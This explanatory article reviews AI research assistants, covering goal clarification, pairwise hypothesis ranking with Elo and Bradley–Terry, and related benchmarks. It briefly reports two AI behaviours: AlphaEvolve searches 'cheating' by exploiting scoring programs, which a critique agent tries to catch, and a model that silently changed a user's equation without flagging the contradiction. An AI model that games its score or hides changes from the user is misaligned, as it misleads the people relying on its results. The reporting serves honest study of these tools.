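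Each participant had a 45-minute introductory session and a 45- to 60-minute interview after three or four weeks of use. Participants could ask the developers for help in a shared channel throughout the study. Two researchers independently coded the interviews and messages for recurring themes, then compared their results with each other and with records of the experiments.

The participants used a web interface that the team had spent nine months developing with colleagues at Google. A mathematician describes a problem in a chat window, and an assistant drafts the problem statement, initial program and scoring program. The mathematician can edit all three, then try them in a short test that displays the scores and often a picture of the candidate. A separate critique agent looks for known ways to exploit the score. After these checks, the mathematician starts the full search, which can take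 several days and thousands of calls to a language model.

Most participants began with a brief description and expected to correct the result. One deliberately didn't think long about the request because it seemed easier to fix the assistant's guess. Participants also usually ran more than one experiment on a problem. They often started an exploratory run, watched how it developed, then stopped it and restarted with a revised setup. Bäuerle and colleagues plot the runs of one participant working on a problem about the connectivity of matrices. The early runs were short, and runs of several days came only after repeated changes. The researchers call this participant representative but don't give the same timeline for the other ten.

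The researchers call this process intentmaking, in which people discover and refine what they want by using the system. They use an existing term, sensemaking, for interpreting the results. In their account, mathematicians alternate between the two.

In one exchange, a participant wanted to cut every edge of a geometric figure with as few hyperplanes (the higher-dimensional equivalent of flat planes) as possible. The number of hyperplanes did not indicate whether AlphaEvolve was getting closer to a better answer. The participant suggested partial credit for cutting most of the edges, but worried that cutting 99% of them was a very different problem from cutting them all. A team member proposed a large penalty for each missed edge, so that the search could pass through incomplete solutions while still favouring complete ones. Choosing this score required knowledge of both the mathematics and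 how AlphaEvolve behaves, and the team member helped with the latter.

Participants usually checked long runs daily or every few days. The programs could exceed 1,000 lines, so participants relied on score charts, pictures and the mathematical objects the programs produced. A rising score wasn't enough to reassure them. One said that when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". The critique agent caught common faults before a run, but new ones appeared during the search.

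Bäuerle and colleagues draw several design recommendations from this:

- Make it cheap to try an idea, and count the cost of checking and revising it as well as the cost of asking.
- Give the user a description of the experiment that they can easily understand and change.
- Make it easy to restart an experiment, branch from it and adjust its scores.
- Put pictures and solutions ahead of code, and summarise each candidate's strategy.
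- Provide tools for finding faults in the scoring program, including ways to compare several scores at once.
- Record how each experiment differs from the last, and let users restore old versions.
- Let users discuss an idea with the assistant without it changing their code.

The last two address specific complaints. Participants lost track of dozens of nearly identical experiments, and when they asked the assistant to change one function, it sometimes ruined the rest of the scoring code.

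Several participants published papers based on their results, so the tool was useful for at least some research. It's unclear how much of that success came from the interface, because the study had no comparison group and participants could consult AlphaEvolve's developers. Participants also had no strict limits on computing. A scientist paying for each run might plan more carefully and restart less often, which the researchers say needs further study.

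### Choosing between code and words

A scoring program makes the ranking exact. The same code scores every candidate, and a sceptic can run it on the winner to check the result. By contrast, when Co-Scientist ranks hypotheses against its research plan configuration, a language model has to decide what each preference means and how much it counts.

An exact score may not measure what the scientist cares about. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (Bérczi, 2026) used AlphaEvolve to look for a formula that ranks singularities, the points where a geometric shape isn't smooth. Bérczi warns that the meaning of such a formula depends on the test cases, the features it uses, the penalties and tie-breakers, and the stopping rule. His scoring program used a finite list of singularities, so a perfect score wouldn't prove that the formula works for others.

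The main drawback of code is how few goals it can express. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) points out that systems like AlphaEvolve work only in fields with automatic evaluators. Novikov and colleagues accept that this rules out tasks that need manual experiments. Finding the cause of ALS is one such task. AlphaEvolve lets users add a language model's grade for qualities that are hard to code, such as simplicity, but that part of the score depends on the model's judgment.

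A scientist might replace a question that code can't score with one that it can. For example, a scientist who wants to explain why an epidemic spreads might ask for a forecast of hospital admissions instead, but a model can forecast admissions well without explaining the spread. Aygün and colleagues similarly distinguish improving predictive models from genuine discovery, which requires reasoning about theories and causes.

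In some fields, a scientist can use both forms. Aygün and colleagues had Co-Scientist propose methods for the single-cell task in words, then used ERA to turn them into code and score them. Only one of Co-Scientist's 12 methods beat every published method on the leaderboard, compared with 29 of the 55 methods that combined pairs of earlier ones. A good idea may have failed because ERA implemented it badly, and one task is little evidence about the quality of Co-Scientist's ideas in general. But the researchers could tell from the scores which proposals worked as programs, without relying on how convincing they sounded.

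The mathematicians in Bäuerle's study also described their goals in words, and a language model drafted the scoring programs from those descriptions. The draft could get the goal wrong, as Co-Scientist can, but the mathematicians could read the code and test it before the search began. Those who rarely wrote code could find mistakes more easily from the test results and pictures than from the code.

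## Finding out whether the system has understood the goal

A scientist who states a goal in words has no code to test, so they may not notice that the system has misread the goal until the hypotheses arrive. A goal is underspecified if it leaves out something the system needs to choose between reasonable readings. The scientist often can't see what is missing because they already know what they meant.

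### One request with two readings

Suppose a scientist asks for "new ways to reduce antibiotic resistance in the *E. coli* that cause urinary infections". A microbiologist might mean making resistant bacteria vulnerable again. A hospital epidemiologist might mean making resistant infections less common. This invented request leads to quite different work:

| | Microbiologist's reading | Epidemiologist's reading |
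|---|---|---|
| What should change | The resistant bacteria | The share of infections that are resistant |
| A possible hypothesis | Blocking a pump that expels the antibiotic makes resistant strains sensitive again | Changing the first-choice antibiotic lowers the share of resistant infections within two years |
| How to test it | Grow resistant strains in the antibiotic, with and without a pump blocker | Compare clinics that changed their prescribing with clinics that didn't |

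Both hypotheses are testable and match the words of the request, so a check for alignment with the goal would pass either. But a microbiologist who received 20 prescribing policies would have wasted the run, even if every policy was sound. Adding "by restoring sensitivity in strains that are already resistant" to the request would have prevented this.

Small changes in the wording of a goal may have large effects on the questions a system proposes. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes an autonomous research agent whose instructions included a few sentences setting the research area. Over 13 development runs, changes to those sentences coincided with large shifts in the topics of the candidate questions. The runs weren't a controlled comparison, so other changes to the system may have contributed.

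*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) classifies an agent's responses to an unclear request into three types: asking a question, stating an assumption and carrying on, or showing no sign of noticing the problem. A stated assumption is useful if the scientist sees it before the run. If it appears only in the final report, the system has already spent hours working from it.

### SciConvBench: do models ask about what is missing?

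*SCICONVBENCH* (Somasekharan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can turn a faulty request into a complete one by asking questions. The researchers started with well-posed problems from fluid mechanics, solid mechanics, materials science and partial differential equations, then removed necessary information in 570 cases and inserted a contradiction in 572.

The model could ask one question per turn and had 11 turns to produce a final specification. A second language model played the user, answering only from the complete request and replying "make a reasonable assumption" when the request didn't cover the question. A third model judged the result. A case counted as a full success only if the specification was correct, it kept the user's intended task, and the model had asked about every planted fault before producing it.

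These are the best rates of full success among the five models tested:

| Field | Missing information | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid mechanics | 28.5% (GPT-5.2) | 65.2% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Solid mechanics | 43.4% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 91.8% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Materials science | 66.2% (GPT-5.2) | 61.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Partial differential equations | 72.1% (GPT-5.2) | 86.3% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

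The abstract gives 52.7% as the best rate for missing information in fluid mechanics, but the discussion gives it as GPT-5.2's overall rate. The table above uses the detailed results for each field.

Models also reached correct specifications without asking about the fault, which the researchers call silent resolution. In one case, the user asked for steady heat conduction through a slab, in which temperatures don't change over time, but supplied an equation in which they do. Gemini 2.5 Pro asked for the slab's length and the temperatures at its two ends. It then dropped the time term from the equation and never mentioned the contradiction. A human annotator counted the contradiction as resolved in the final specification. But if the user had meant the equation and misdescribed the problem, the model would have set up the wrong calculation.

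The same model handled a different contradiction well. The simulated user wanted to apply Bernoulli's equation, which assumes that no energy is lost, to a hydraulic jump, where flowing water suddenly deepens and loses a lot of energy. The model pointed out the conflict and asked how to account for the loss. The user then told it to use the momentum equation instead.

These models had instructions to look for gaps and contradictions. When Somasekharan and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a simpler instruction to ask whatever it naturally would, its success rate with contradictions fell by 18 percentage points in fluid mechanics and 11 in materials science. For missing information, the simpler instruction worked as well or better in three of the four fields. A scientist could therefore benefit from asking a system to look for contradictions.

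The percentages are approximate, since the main judge agreed with a human annotator in 71% of 80 sampled cases about whether the model had properly asked about the faults. The problems were at undergraduate to early graduate level, and a request for new hypotheses may be harder to clarify because there is no complete version to compare it with.

Newer models seem to ask better questions. *PersonaScienceBench* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2026) reused 40 SciConvBench cases. In the cases with missing information, Claude Opus 5.5 recovered 99% of the withheld facts, GPT-6 Astra 89% and GPT-5 mini 68%. These figures aren't comparable with the table above because they count individual facts rather than fully correct cases. The same model played both the agent and the researcher, which could make the conversation easier.

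GPT-6 Astra sometimes failed even after recovering every missing fact. Such cases made up 20% to 42% of its failures, depending on which of four personal profiles Wu and colleagues gave the simulated researcher. A scientist who has answered all the system's questions should still read the specification the system then writes.

### When clarification helps

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how much it helps to get clarification at different points in a long task. The study used 84 incomplete versions of tasks from three benchmarks, covering software tools, office work and code repair. Each version lacked a particular kind of information, such as the goal (what to deliver) or the input (which data to use).

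The agents couldn't ask for the missing information. The researchers inserted it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions the model normally took with complete instructions. They also ran each task with complete instructions from the start and with no clarification. They did more than 6,000 runs across four models.

Timing mattered most on MCP-Atlas, the software-tool benchmark. The figures below show the share of tasks that an agent completed in at least one of three attempts:

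| When the agent received the information | Missing goal | Missing input |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| After 10% of the run | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| After 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| After 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| After 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| After 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

According to Gulati and colleagues, the difference arises because the goal affects almost every action, while the choice of data affects only some. An agent can also sometimes find the right data by exploring.

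The other two benchmarks don't show such a sharp decline. In code repair, agents that learned the goal 90% of the way through the run succeeded on 71% of tasks, compared with 46% for those that never learned it. The office tasks were so hard that agents rarely succeeded even with complete instructions, and the timing of goal information had no reliable effect. According to the abstract, clarification after the midpoint is worse than none, but only some of the results support this.

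None of these tasks involved generating hypotheses. However, Co-Scientist copies the goal into most of its agents' instructions, so misreading it could affect most of a run there too. This is a reason to settle the goal before the run starts, when correcting it takes almost no effort.

A scientist can't count on the agent to ask about the goal in time. In a separate study of 300 sessions on office tasks, the agents could ask a simulated user for help. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average at the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. GPT-5.2 asked in more sessions than Claude but completed fewer successfully (3% compared with 11%), though the two models differ in many other ways.

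### An agent with nobody to answer it

Emami, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tried something similar on scientific work. They gave a GPT-5 mini agent ten discovery tasks, each running from an initial idea to a final report, under three conditions:

| Condition | Questions asked, all ten tasks | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No tool for asking the user | 0 | 0.39 |
| A tool for asking, with encouragement to seek feedback | 1 | 0.36 |
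| The same tool, with an instruction to ask before every action | 92 | 0.24 |

Each question received an automatic reply telling the agent to continue, so the agent was interrupted without getting any new information. Because no person answered, the lower score doesn't show that consulting people makes an agent worse. To test that, the researchers would have to compare the automatic replies with answers from someone who knew the task. The drop from 0.39 to 0.36 is also hard to interpret, since it comes from ten tasks and a single question.

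The agent had a tool for asking questions and was encouraged to use it, but it asked only one question across ten long tasks. Emami and colleagues report that it preferred to make assumptions, for example when an important resource was unavailable. When it had to ask before every action, 71% of its questions were requests for an assessment of its work and 25% were requests for guidance, such as a choice between options. An agent that asks when told to may still not know which questions matter.

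### Checks before a long run

No scientists answered the questions in these experiments, so the results don't measure how much a check before the run would help. They do show that a system may proceed on an unstated guess. Scientists can look for such guesses in four ways before starting a long run, though few systems allow all four.

The most direct way to check is to read the parsed goal and criteria. Google's Hypothesis Generation shows its finished plan before the run, and AlphaEvolve's web interface shows the problem statement and scoring program. Emami and colleagues also describe systems that let people comment on a plan before the agents carry it out, including Organa, a robotic assistant for chemistry, and SciSciGPT, which studies science itself. The scientist should look for anything the system has dropped or added, and for phrases that could still be read in two ways. If the plan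 for the *E. coli* request says only "reduce resistance", the goal is still ambiguous.

If the scientist can chat with the system before the run, as in Hypothesis Generation and AlphaEvolve's web interface, they can ask it to restate the goal. A restatement can keep the same ambiguity, so it's better to ask what experiment would test a typical answer, what the system would exclude, and what it has assumed. For the *E. coli* request, a proposal to grow bacteria or to compare clinics would show how the system had interpreted the goal.

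Some systems restate the goal for their own use. *PriM* (2025) describes a materials-discovery system in which an agent rewrites the research goal as a short, keyword-focused statement for searching scientific databases. The agent's instructions are to keep critical scientific details and remove general descriptive phrases. It might remove a phrase such as "in strains that are already resistant" as too general, even though the whole request depends on it, and a scientist would need to see the rewritten version to notice.

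Other systems take human feedback only on the finished output. Emami and colleagues put Kosmos and The AI Scientist-v2 in this group. Before using one, a scientist can ask an ordinary chatbot to list possible readings of the goal, then reword the goal to exclude the wrong ones. This can expose an ambiguity, but it can't show which reading the research system would have used.

A scientist can use a short trial to check how the system interprets the goal. Hypothesis Generation has a quicker standard run, AlphaEvolve has short tests, and OpenScientist lets people step in after the first of its ten default rounds. One good trial doesn't guarantee that the long run will follow the same interpretation, because a language model may read the same text differently next time. The scientist should add any clarifications made during the trial to the goal itself.

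Finally, the scientist can inspect the first hypotheses early enough to stop the run. Co-Scientist accepts direction between rounds, and Agent Laboratory and Robin allow review between stages. Denario, another multi-stage research system, lets people edit the material passed between stages. A single irrelevant hypothesis may be a poor idea, but if most of the first ten concern prescribing when the scientist works on bacterial pumps, the system has probably misread the goal.

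Noticing that a system has misunderstood the goal is of limited use if the user can't correct it. For *InterDeepResearch*, Pan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight frequent users of tools that search the web and write research reports. One said they noticed the research had strayed from what they expected but could "only watch helplessly". With most existing tools, users had to wait for the report or abandon the run and start again with a revised request. The researchers built a tool that users can interrupt at any point.

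## Ranking hypotheses by pairwise comparison

A run can produce far more hypotheses than a scientist has time to read, so the system has to choose which to list first. Co-Scientist and Robin both use a language model as a judge in place of a human reviewer. The judge reads two hypotheses at a time and picks the better one, and the software turns the wins and losses into a ranking.

### Why systems compare hypotheses in pairs

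It would be simpler for the judge to score each hypothesis separately, say from 1 to 10. But a 7 has no fixed meaning, and the model may give one hypothesis a 7 and a weaker one an 8 because it read them in separate conversations. If it reads them together, it only has to choose the better one. Gottweis and colleagues seem to have had this problem in mind when they wrote one of the prompts for Co-Scientist's judge. The prompt includes the Reflection agent's review of each hypothesis and an instruction to disregard any scores in the reviews because they may not be comparable.

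Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) also chose pairwise judgments for *HypoEvolve* as a practical way to rank open-ended text. Their system develops a small population of hypotheses over several generations and keeps those that do best in the comparisons.

Comparing every pair of *n* hypotheses takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 45 for 10 hypotheses, 300 for 25 and 4,950 for 100. In its standard set-up, HypoEvolve never has more than 12 hypotheses to rank, so it can compare every pair. Co-Scientist keeps adding hypotheses and has to choose which pairs to compare.

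Pairwise comparison also loses information. A narrow win counts as much as an overwhelming one, though Gottweis and colleagues cite a possible extension to their method that takes the margin of victory into account. Co-Scientist's judge has to name a winner even if both hypotheses are poor, whereas HypoEvolve's judge can declare a tie.

### How Co-Scientist runs its tournament

Every hypothesis enters Co-Scientist's tournament with an Elo rating of 1200. In the published pseudocode, it enters after the Reflection agent has reviewed it. Under the published rule, the scientist's seed hypotheses also start at 1200, even if the scientist thinks they are more promising.

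The Ranking agent then selects pairs of hypotheses for matches. In their description of the methods, Gottweis and colleagues say that it favours pairs with similar content, as measured by the Proximity agent, and prioritises new and top-ranked hypotheses. Their pseudocode differs slightly, favouring new hypotheses and pairs with similar ratings.

Comparing hypotheses with similar content helps the system find the best version of an idea. The system also favors matches between hypotheses with similar ratings because those results are the hardest to predict. A match between the best and worst hypotheses in the pool would rarely change the ranking.

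To save computing time, the Ranking agent uses a longer form of comparison for top-ranked hypotheses than for the rest:

| | Lower-ranked hypotheses | Top-ranked hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Form | A single answer with a short rationale | A simulated debate among experts, usually 3 to 5 turns and at most 10 |
| Taken from the scientist's request | Goal, preferences, desired attributes | Goal, preferences |
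| Other material | Both hypotheses, their reviews, any notes | Both hypotheses, their reviews, any notes |
| Built-in considerations | None listed | Correctness, usefulness, detail, novelty, desirability |
| Result | Hypothesis 1 or 2 | Hypothesis 1 or 2 |

A language model writes every expert's part in the debate, so no outside opinions come in, but the format makes the model raise questions and look for weaknesses before it chooses. Gottweis and colleagues also found that debates reduced the judge's tendency to favour a hypothesis because of its position in the prompt.

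### Where the scientist's criteria enter a match

Both prompts have a blank for the scientist's preferences, but only the prompt for lower-ranked hypotheses has one for the desired attributes. In the ALS example, the system recorded "Feasibility" as an attribute. A debate between two leading hypotheses would still cover something similar, because its built-in considerations include practical applicability, but an attribute such as low cost is more likely to be left out. If the scientist can see the plan before the run, they should check that anything important appears under preferences.

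The built-in considerations apply whether or not the scientist asked for them. The debate prompt also has the experts assume that only one of the two hypotheses can be implemented. This assumption seems to matter in a sample debate from Gottweis and colleagues comparing two explanations of ALS.

One hypothesis was that the protein TDP-43 gets stuck at the nuclear pore. The other was that the integrated stress response, a cell's general reaction to stress, triggers the disease instead of resulting from it. The simulated experts considered the stress hypothesis bolder but short of evidence and technically difficult to test. One said that "given that we can only choose one, I'd prefer the more grounded approach". The nuclear pore hypothesis won, partly because its experiments were standard and the antibodies were commercially available.

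That is a sensible choice for a laboratory that can afford only one experiment. A laboratory with money for five might want to include the risky hypothesis, but the tournament would still compare each pair as if only one could go ahead. A scientist who wants some risky hypotheses on the shortlist could say so in the preferences, though this may not fully offset the assumption in the prompt. Hypotheses below the top few places are also worth checking, since a risky one may have lost for reasons that don't apply to that laboratory.

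### How Elo ratings change after a match

Before each match, the Elo system calculates an expected result for each side from the difference in their ratings:

expected result = 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

Here *d* is the opponent's rating minus the hypothesis's own rating. If there are no ties, the expected result is the predicted probability of winning. Equal ratings give 0.5. After the match, the rating changes according to how far the result differed from this prediction:

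new rating = old rating + *K* × (actual result − expected result)

The actual result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The update constant *K* sets how much one match can change a rating.

Suppose a new hypothesis rated 1200 meets one rated 1400. The difference *d* is 200, and 10^(200/400) is about 3.16, so the new hypothesis has an expected result of 1/4.16, or 0.24. With *K* set to 32, a common value in chess, the possible outcomes are:

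| | New hypothesis | Established hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Before the match | 1200 | 1400 |
| If the new hypothesis wins | 1224 | 1376 |
| If the new hypothesis loses | 1192 | 1408 |

An upset moves about 24 points from the loser's rating to the winner's, while the expected result moves about 8.

The value of 32 is only for illustration. Neither the update constant nor the formula appears in the methods or pseudocode of Gottweis and colleagues' paper. In the pseudocode, the Ranking agent calculates new ratings from the outcome.

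The constant *K* matters most for hypotheses that arrive late in a run. With *K* at 32, a new hypothesis would have to win ten matches in a row against opponents rated 1400 before its rating passed 1400. With *K* at 64, it would need five wins, but a single bad judgment would also change the ratings twice as much. Co-Scientist partly makes up for a late start by giving new hypotheses priority in matches. Even so, a good hypothesis that appears shortly before the run ends may finish below weaker ones that have had more matches.

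The order of the matches also affects the ratings slightly. Suppose hypotheses A, B and C all start at 1200, A beats B, and B beats C. With *K* at 32, B finishes at 1200.7 if it played A first and at 1199.3 if it played C first.

### How the ranking shapes new hypotheses

Co-Scientist also uses the ranking to decide which hypotheses to develop further. In the pseudocode, when hypotheses stop improving, the Evolution agent starts work on the five highest-ranked ones. It can combine two of them, simplify one, make an experiment more practical, or use several as inspiration for a different hypothesis.

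Each new version goes to the Reflection agent for review and then enters the tournament with a rating of 1200, even if the hypothesis it came from is rated much higher. The two are often similar, which makes a direct match between them more likely because the Ranking agent prioritizes matches between similar hypotheses.

Gottweis and colleagues say that making revised hypotheses compete with the originals protects good hypotheses from flawed revisions. If a change makes a hypothesis worse, the new version should lose matches and rank lower while the original stays near the top. This works only if the judge detects the flaw. A revision that adds a plausible but wrong mechanism could beat the original, and the Evolution agent might then build on the mistake.

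The Meta-review agent summarizes recurring criticisms, and the software adds this summary to the other agents' prompts in the next round. The agents "learn" only through these longer prompts, because the underlying model doesn't change.

Gottweis and colleagues illustrate this with a search for existing drugs to treat ALS. Suppose 90% of reviews note that a drug can't easily pass from the blood into the brain. If the Meta-review agent includes this problem in its summary, every later review should check for it. The Generation agent uses the summary selectively, so that it doesn't write hypotheses only to satisfy earlier reviews.

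A sample summary from the ALS work includes advice that a good supervisor might give a student. Proposals should show that a mechanism causes the disease and isn't just a consequence of it, name specific molecules, and explain why the disease affects motor neurons in particular. When it is unclear whether a simple or a complex hypothesis is better, the summary recommends favouring whichever can be tested within a reasonable time and budget.

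That last piece of advice is a choice about research strategy. A scientist looking for a quick project would probably agree with it, but one planning a ten-year programme might not. Once it is in the prompts, the advice can influence both which hypotheses the system writes and how it judges them. The Meta-review prompt also includes the scientist's preferences, so a preference for long-term projects would be worth stating.

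The same process can amplify a misunderstanding of the goal. If the system interprets a request about antibiotic resistance as a question about prescribing, the winning hypotheses will tend to concern prescribing, and the Evolution agent will produce more of them. Co-Scientist has some protection against a narrow search because the Evolution agent sometimes deliberately moves away from existing hypotheses and the Generation agent looks for unexplored areas. But both agents still work from the same interpretation of the goal.

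HypoEvolve uses fixed rules, which make it easier to see how ranking affects the creation of new hypotheses. It keeps six hypotheses and creates six more in each generation. To choose a parent, it picks two of the six at random and takes the higher-ranked one. The top hypothesis therefore wins a third of these draws, the fifth wins one in 15, and the sixth never wins. The system then ranks all 12 and discards the bottom six, whereas Co-Scientist leaves losing hypotheses in the pool.

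Liu and colleagues tested the effect of choosing parent hypotheses by rank in HypoEvolve, keeping the agents' scientific tasks and the number of hypotheses the same. Choosing by rank improved both the average and the lowest scores in the population, so the ranking affects what the system writes, at least in HypoEvolve.

The ranking also determines what goes into Co-Scientist's final research overview, which in the pseudocode draws on only the top ten hypotheses. The scientist gets the ranked list too, but someone who reads only the overview may never learn about the lower-ranked hypotheses.

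### The Bradley–Terry model

Robin and HypoEvolve use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each hypothesis a positive number called its strength. The probability that hypothesis A beats hypothesis B is

strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

If A has a strength of 3 and B has a strength of 1, A should win 75% of the time. The software estimates the strengths by finding the values that make the observed wins and losses most probable.

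For example, suppose A beats B in three of four comparisons, B beats C in three of four, and the judge never compares A with C. Strengths of 9, 3 and 1 fit these results exactly and predict that A would beat C 90% of the time. The model can therefore rank hypotheses even when the judge hasn't compared every pair.

Elo's formula for the expected result is the Bradley–Terry formula with strength defined as 10^(rating/400). A hypothesis rated 1400 is then 3.16 times as strong as one rated 1200 and should win 76% of their matches.

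Elo and Bradley–Terry differ in how the software estimates the values. Elo adjusts two ratings after each match, which suits a system like Co-Scientist that adds hypotheses throughout a run. A Bradley–Terry fit uses all the results at once, so the order of the comparisons doesn't matter, but the software has to refit when new results arrive. The fit also has no best finite strength for an undefeated hypothesis, because a higher value always fits its results better. Software can deal with this by pulling extreme values towards the average.

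Researchers can extend the model to account for a judge's biases. An analysis in *BioDisco* (2025), which describes another multi-agent system for generating hypotheses, adjusts for the order in which the judge sees two items. One way to do this is to multiply the strength of the item shown first by a constant. If the constant is 1.5, the first of two equally strong hypotheses should win 60% of the time.

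In that analysis, the item shown first had a statistically significant advantage in judgments of novelty and verifiability, but there wasn't enough evidence of an effect on relevance or significance. A version of the model that allowed ties gave very similar results. An order effect like this could change a ranking if one hypothesis appeared first more often than another, so a system should vary the order or show each pair in both orders.

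### How Robin ranks assays and drugs

Robin (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) ranks twice between receiving the name of a disease and recommending drugs. It first identifies ten possible disease mechanisms and writes a report on each, including a laboratory test, or assay, that could show whether a drug affects that mechanism. The judge compares the reports in pairs, and Robin builds the rest of its plan around the top-ranked report.

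Robin then proposes 30 drugs to try in that assay and writes a detailed report on each one. The judge compares these reports on the scientific rationale, the drug's pharmacological profile and the methods of the supporting studies. Scientists can review the resulting list before testing anything.

Robin compares every pair when there are 25 or fewer candidates, which takes at most 300 comparisons. Otherwise, it selects 300 pairs at random. For 30 drugs, that is about 69% of the 435 possible pairs, assuming no pair is selected twice, and each drug appears in 20 comparisons on average. Robin then ranks the drugs by their estimated strengths, using the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, which is another name for the approach described above.

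For macular degeneration, the top-ranked assay measured how well cells at the back of the eye clear away waste. Ghareeb and colleagues tested the top five drugs on the list, including Y-27632, which improved waste clearance. Robin's later work on related drugs led to ripasudil, its main candidate.

The choice of assay probably affects the outcome more than the order of the drugs. The scientists tested several drugs from the list, so a small change near the top might not have mattered much, but only one assay could come first. When the judge saw an identical pair again, it made the same choice 88% of the time. If it is about as consistent when comparing assays, around five of the 45 choices might change in a repeat run, which could change the winner if the leading assays were close. A scientist using Robin should therefore look at the second- and third-placed assays before moving on to drugs.

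Robin also uses human preferences differently from Co-Scientist. Ghareeb and colleagues had experts compare pairs of drug hypotheses, then had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write the judge's prompt from the results. The aim was for the judge to choose as the experts would. OpenAI's o4-mini writes the hypotheses and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet judges them, so that the same model doesn't write and judge the hypotheses.

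Learning from experts' choices has an advantage over asking them for a list of criteria, because they may not be able to explain everything that affects those choices. But a scientist who enters only the name of a disease gets a judge based on other people's preferences. If those experts favoured drugs with plenty of human safety data, the judge might too, even when the scientist wants unusual compounds to study in cells. The preprint promises public code, so a laboratory with a programmer could build a new prompt from its own experts' choices.

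### What a rating can't mean

An Elo rating measures a hypothesis only relative to the others in the same pool. Adding 500 points to every rating would not change the expected result of any comparison. With the standard formula, the average stays at the starting value of 1200 because the winner gains as many points as the loser loses. A hypothesis rated 1400 is therefore 200 points above its pool's average, even if every idea in the pool is bad.

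A scientist who runs the same goal twice therefore can't tell which run went better by comparing the highest ratings. The hypotheses from both runs have to compete in one tournament. Gottweis and colleagues compared Co-Scientist with other language models this way, by entering hypotheses from all of them in the same tournament. A scientist could do something similar by entering the best hypotheses from one run as seed hypotheses in another.

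Ratings are more useful for comparing hypotheses within a run. For each of 203 goals, Gottweis and colleagues divided the hypotheses into ten groups according to when the system created them. On average, the best rating in each group was higher for later groups. This suggests that the judge preferred the later hypotheses, but it doesn't show how good any of the hypotheses were.

HypoEvolve also has to handle a changing pool, since it calculates new strengths in every generation. It converts strengths into scores that average 50 at the start of a run. In later generations, it shifts the scale so that the surviving hypotheses' scores line up with their earlier ones. This lets researchers follow progress within a run, but every run starts from the same average.

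Even within one pool, ratings are comparable only if enough matches link the hypotheses. Suppose an ALS run produces ten hypotheses about the nuclear pore and ten about mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell's energy. If no match compares hypotheses from different groups, each group will have an average rating of 1200, even if every mitochondrial hypothesis is better than every nuclear pore one. Co-Scientist's preference for pairing similar hypotheses makes this separation slightly more likely. Its extra matches for top-ranked hypotheses should help connect the groups, if some of those matches are between topics.

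Elo and Bradley–Terry also assume that preferences don't run in circles. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should usually beat C. A judge with several criteria can easily break this rule. Suppose three hypotheses rank as follows:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | A | B | C |
| Feasibility | B | C | A |
| Supporting evidence | C | A | B |

If the judge picks whichever hypothesis is better on two of the three criteria, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same strength and predicts a 50% chance of either hypothesis winning each match, although the judge's choice is the same every time. If all three start with an Elo rating of 1200, *K* is 32, and the matches take place in that order, the final ratings are 1198.5 for A, 1200.7 for B and 1200.8 for C, and C ranks first only because of the order of the matches.

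The three hypotheses differ a great deal, and the best choice depends on whether novelty, feasibility or evidence matters most. But their ratings would be almost equal, so the scientist might conclude that it doesn't matter which one to pursue. This is another reason to state any clear priority in the goal. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that Elo has limitations, citing work by Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan on this kind of circular result, but they consider Elo a good proxy for relative ranking.

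An Elo rating also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. A hypothesis that has just entered the tournament and one that has won half of 40 matches against average opponents may both have a rating of about 1200, although the second rating is based on much more evidence. A scientist comparing two close ratings would need the number of matches behind each, and preferably the judge's reasons, to know how seriously to take the difference.

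Ratings predict which hypothesis the judge will prefer, not the probability that a hypothesis is true. With an expected result of 0.76, both hypotheses could still be false, or both could be true if they describe different parts of the same disease. More matches could make the ratings more stable, but they would add no new observations of the disease.

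## Ranking hypotheses by scores, expected value or surprise

A tournament rating combines every criterion into one number, so a scientist can't tell from it whether a hypothesis won for its novelty or its feasibility. Some systems score each criterion separately. Others estimate the value of testing an idea, or look for results that would contradict a language model's predictions.

### Separate scores for each criterion

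The first version of The AI Scientist scores every idea from 1 to 10 for interestingness, novelty and feasibility. According to *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, the system that proposes the ideas also scores them. It is instructed to act as an ambitious doctoral student hoping to publish a significant paper, which may encourage generous scores.

The system also checks novelty by running up to ten rounds of searches on Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, and discarding ideas that closely resemble published work. The interestingness and feasibility scores depend on the model's judgment alone. The system then picks a promising idea to test, but the paper's description of this step gives no formula for combining the three scores.

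The paper that passed peer review at a workshop is weak evidence that such scores identify good ideas, because it came from the later version of the system and the researchers picked the most promising outputs by hand at every stage. They chose three manuscripts based on whether the idea suited the workshop, the code worked as intended and the formatting was correct.

In TianJi, a system for atmospheric science, one agent scores the others' ideas. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TianJi An autonomous AI meteorologist for discovering physical mechanisms in atmospheric science*, describe a debate with four steps:

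1. Researcher agents search the literature and propose hypotheses on the user's topic.
2. A host agent scores each hypothesis for scientificity, rationality, novelty and effectiveness.
3. The researcher agents criticise one another's hypotheses and revise their own, and the host scores them again.
4. After the last round, a chief scientist agent chooses the final hypothesis.

The user can set the number of researcher agents, their specialties, their speaking order and the number of rounds. Zhang and colleagues don't list the four criteria or their weights among the settings.

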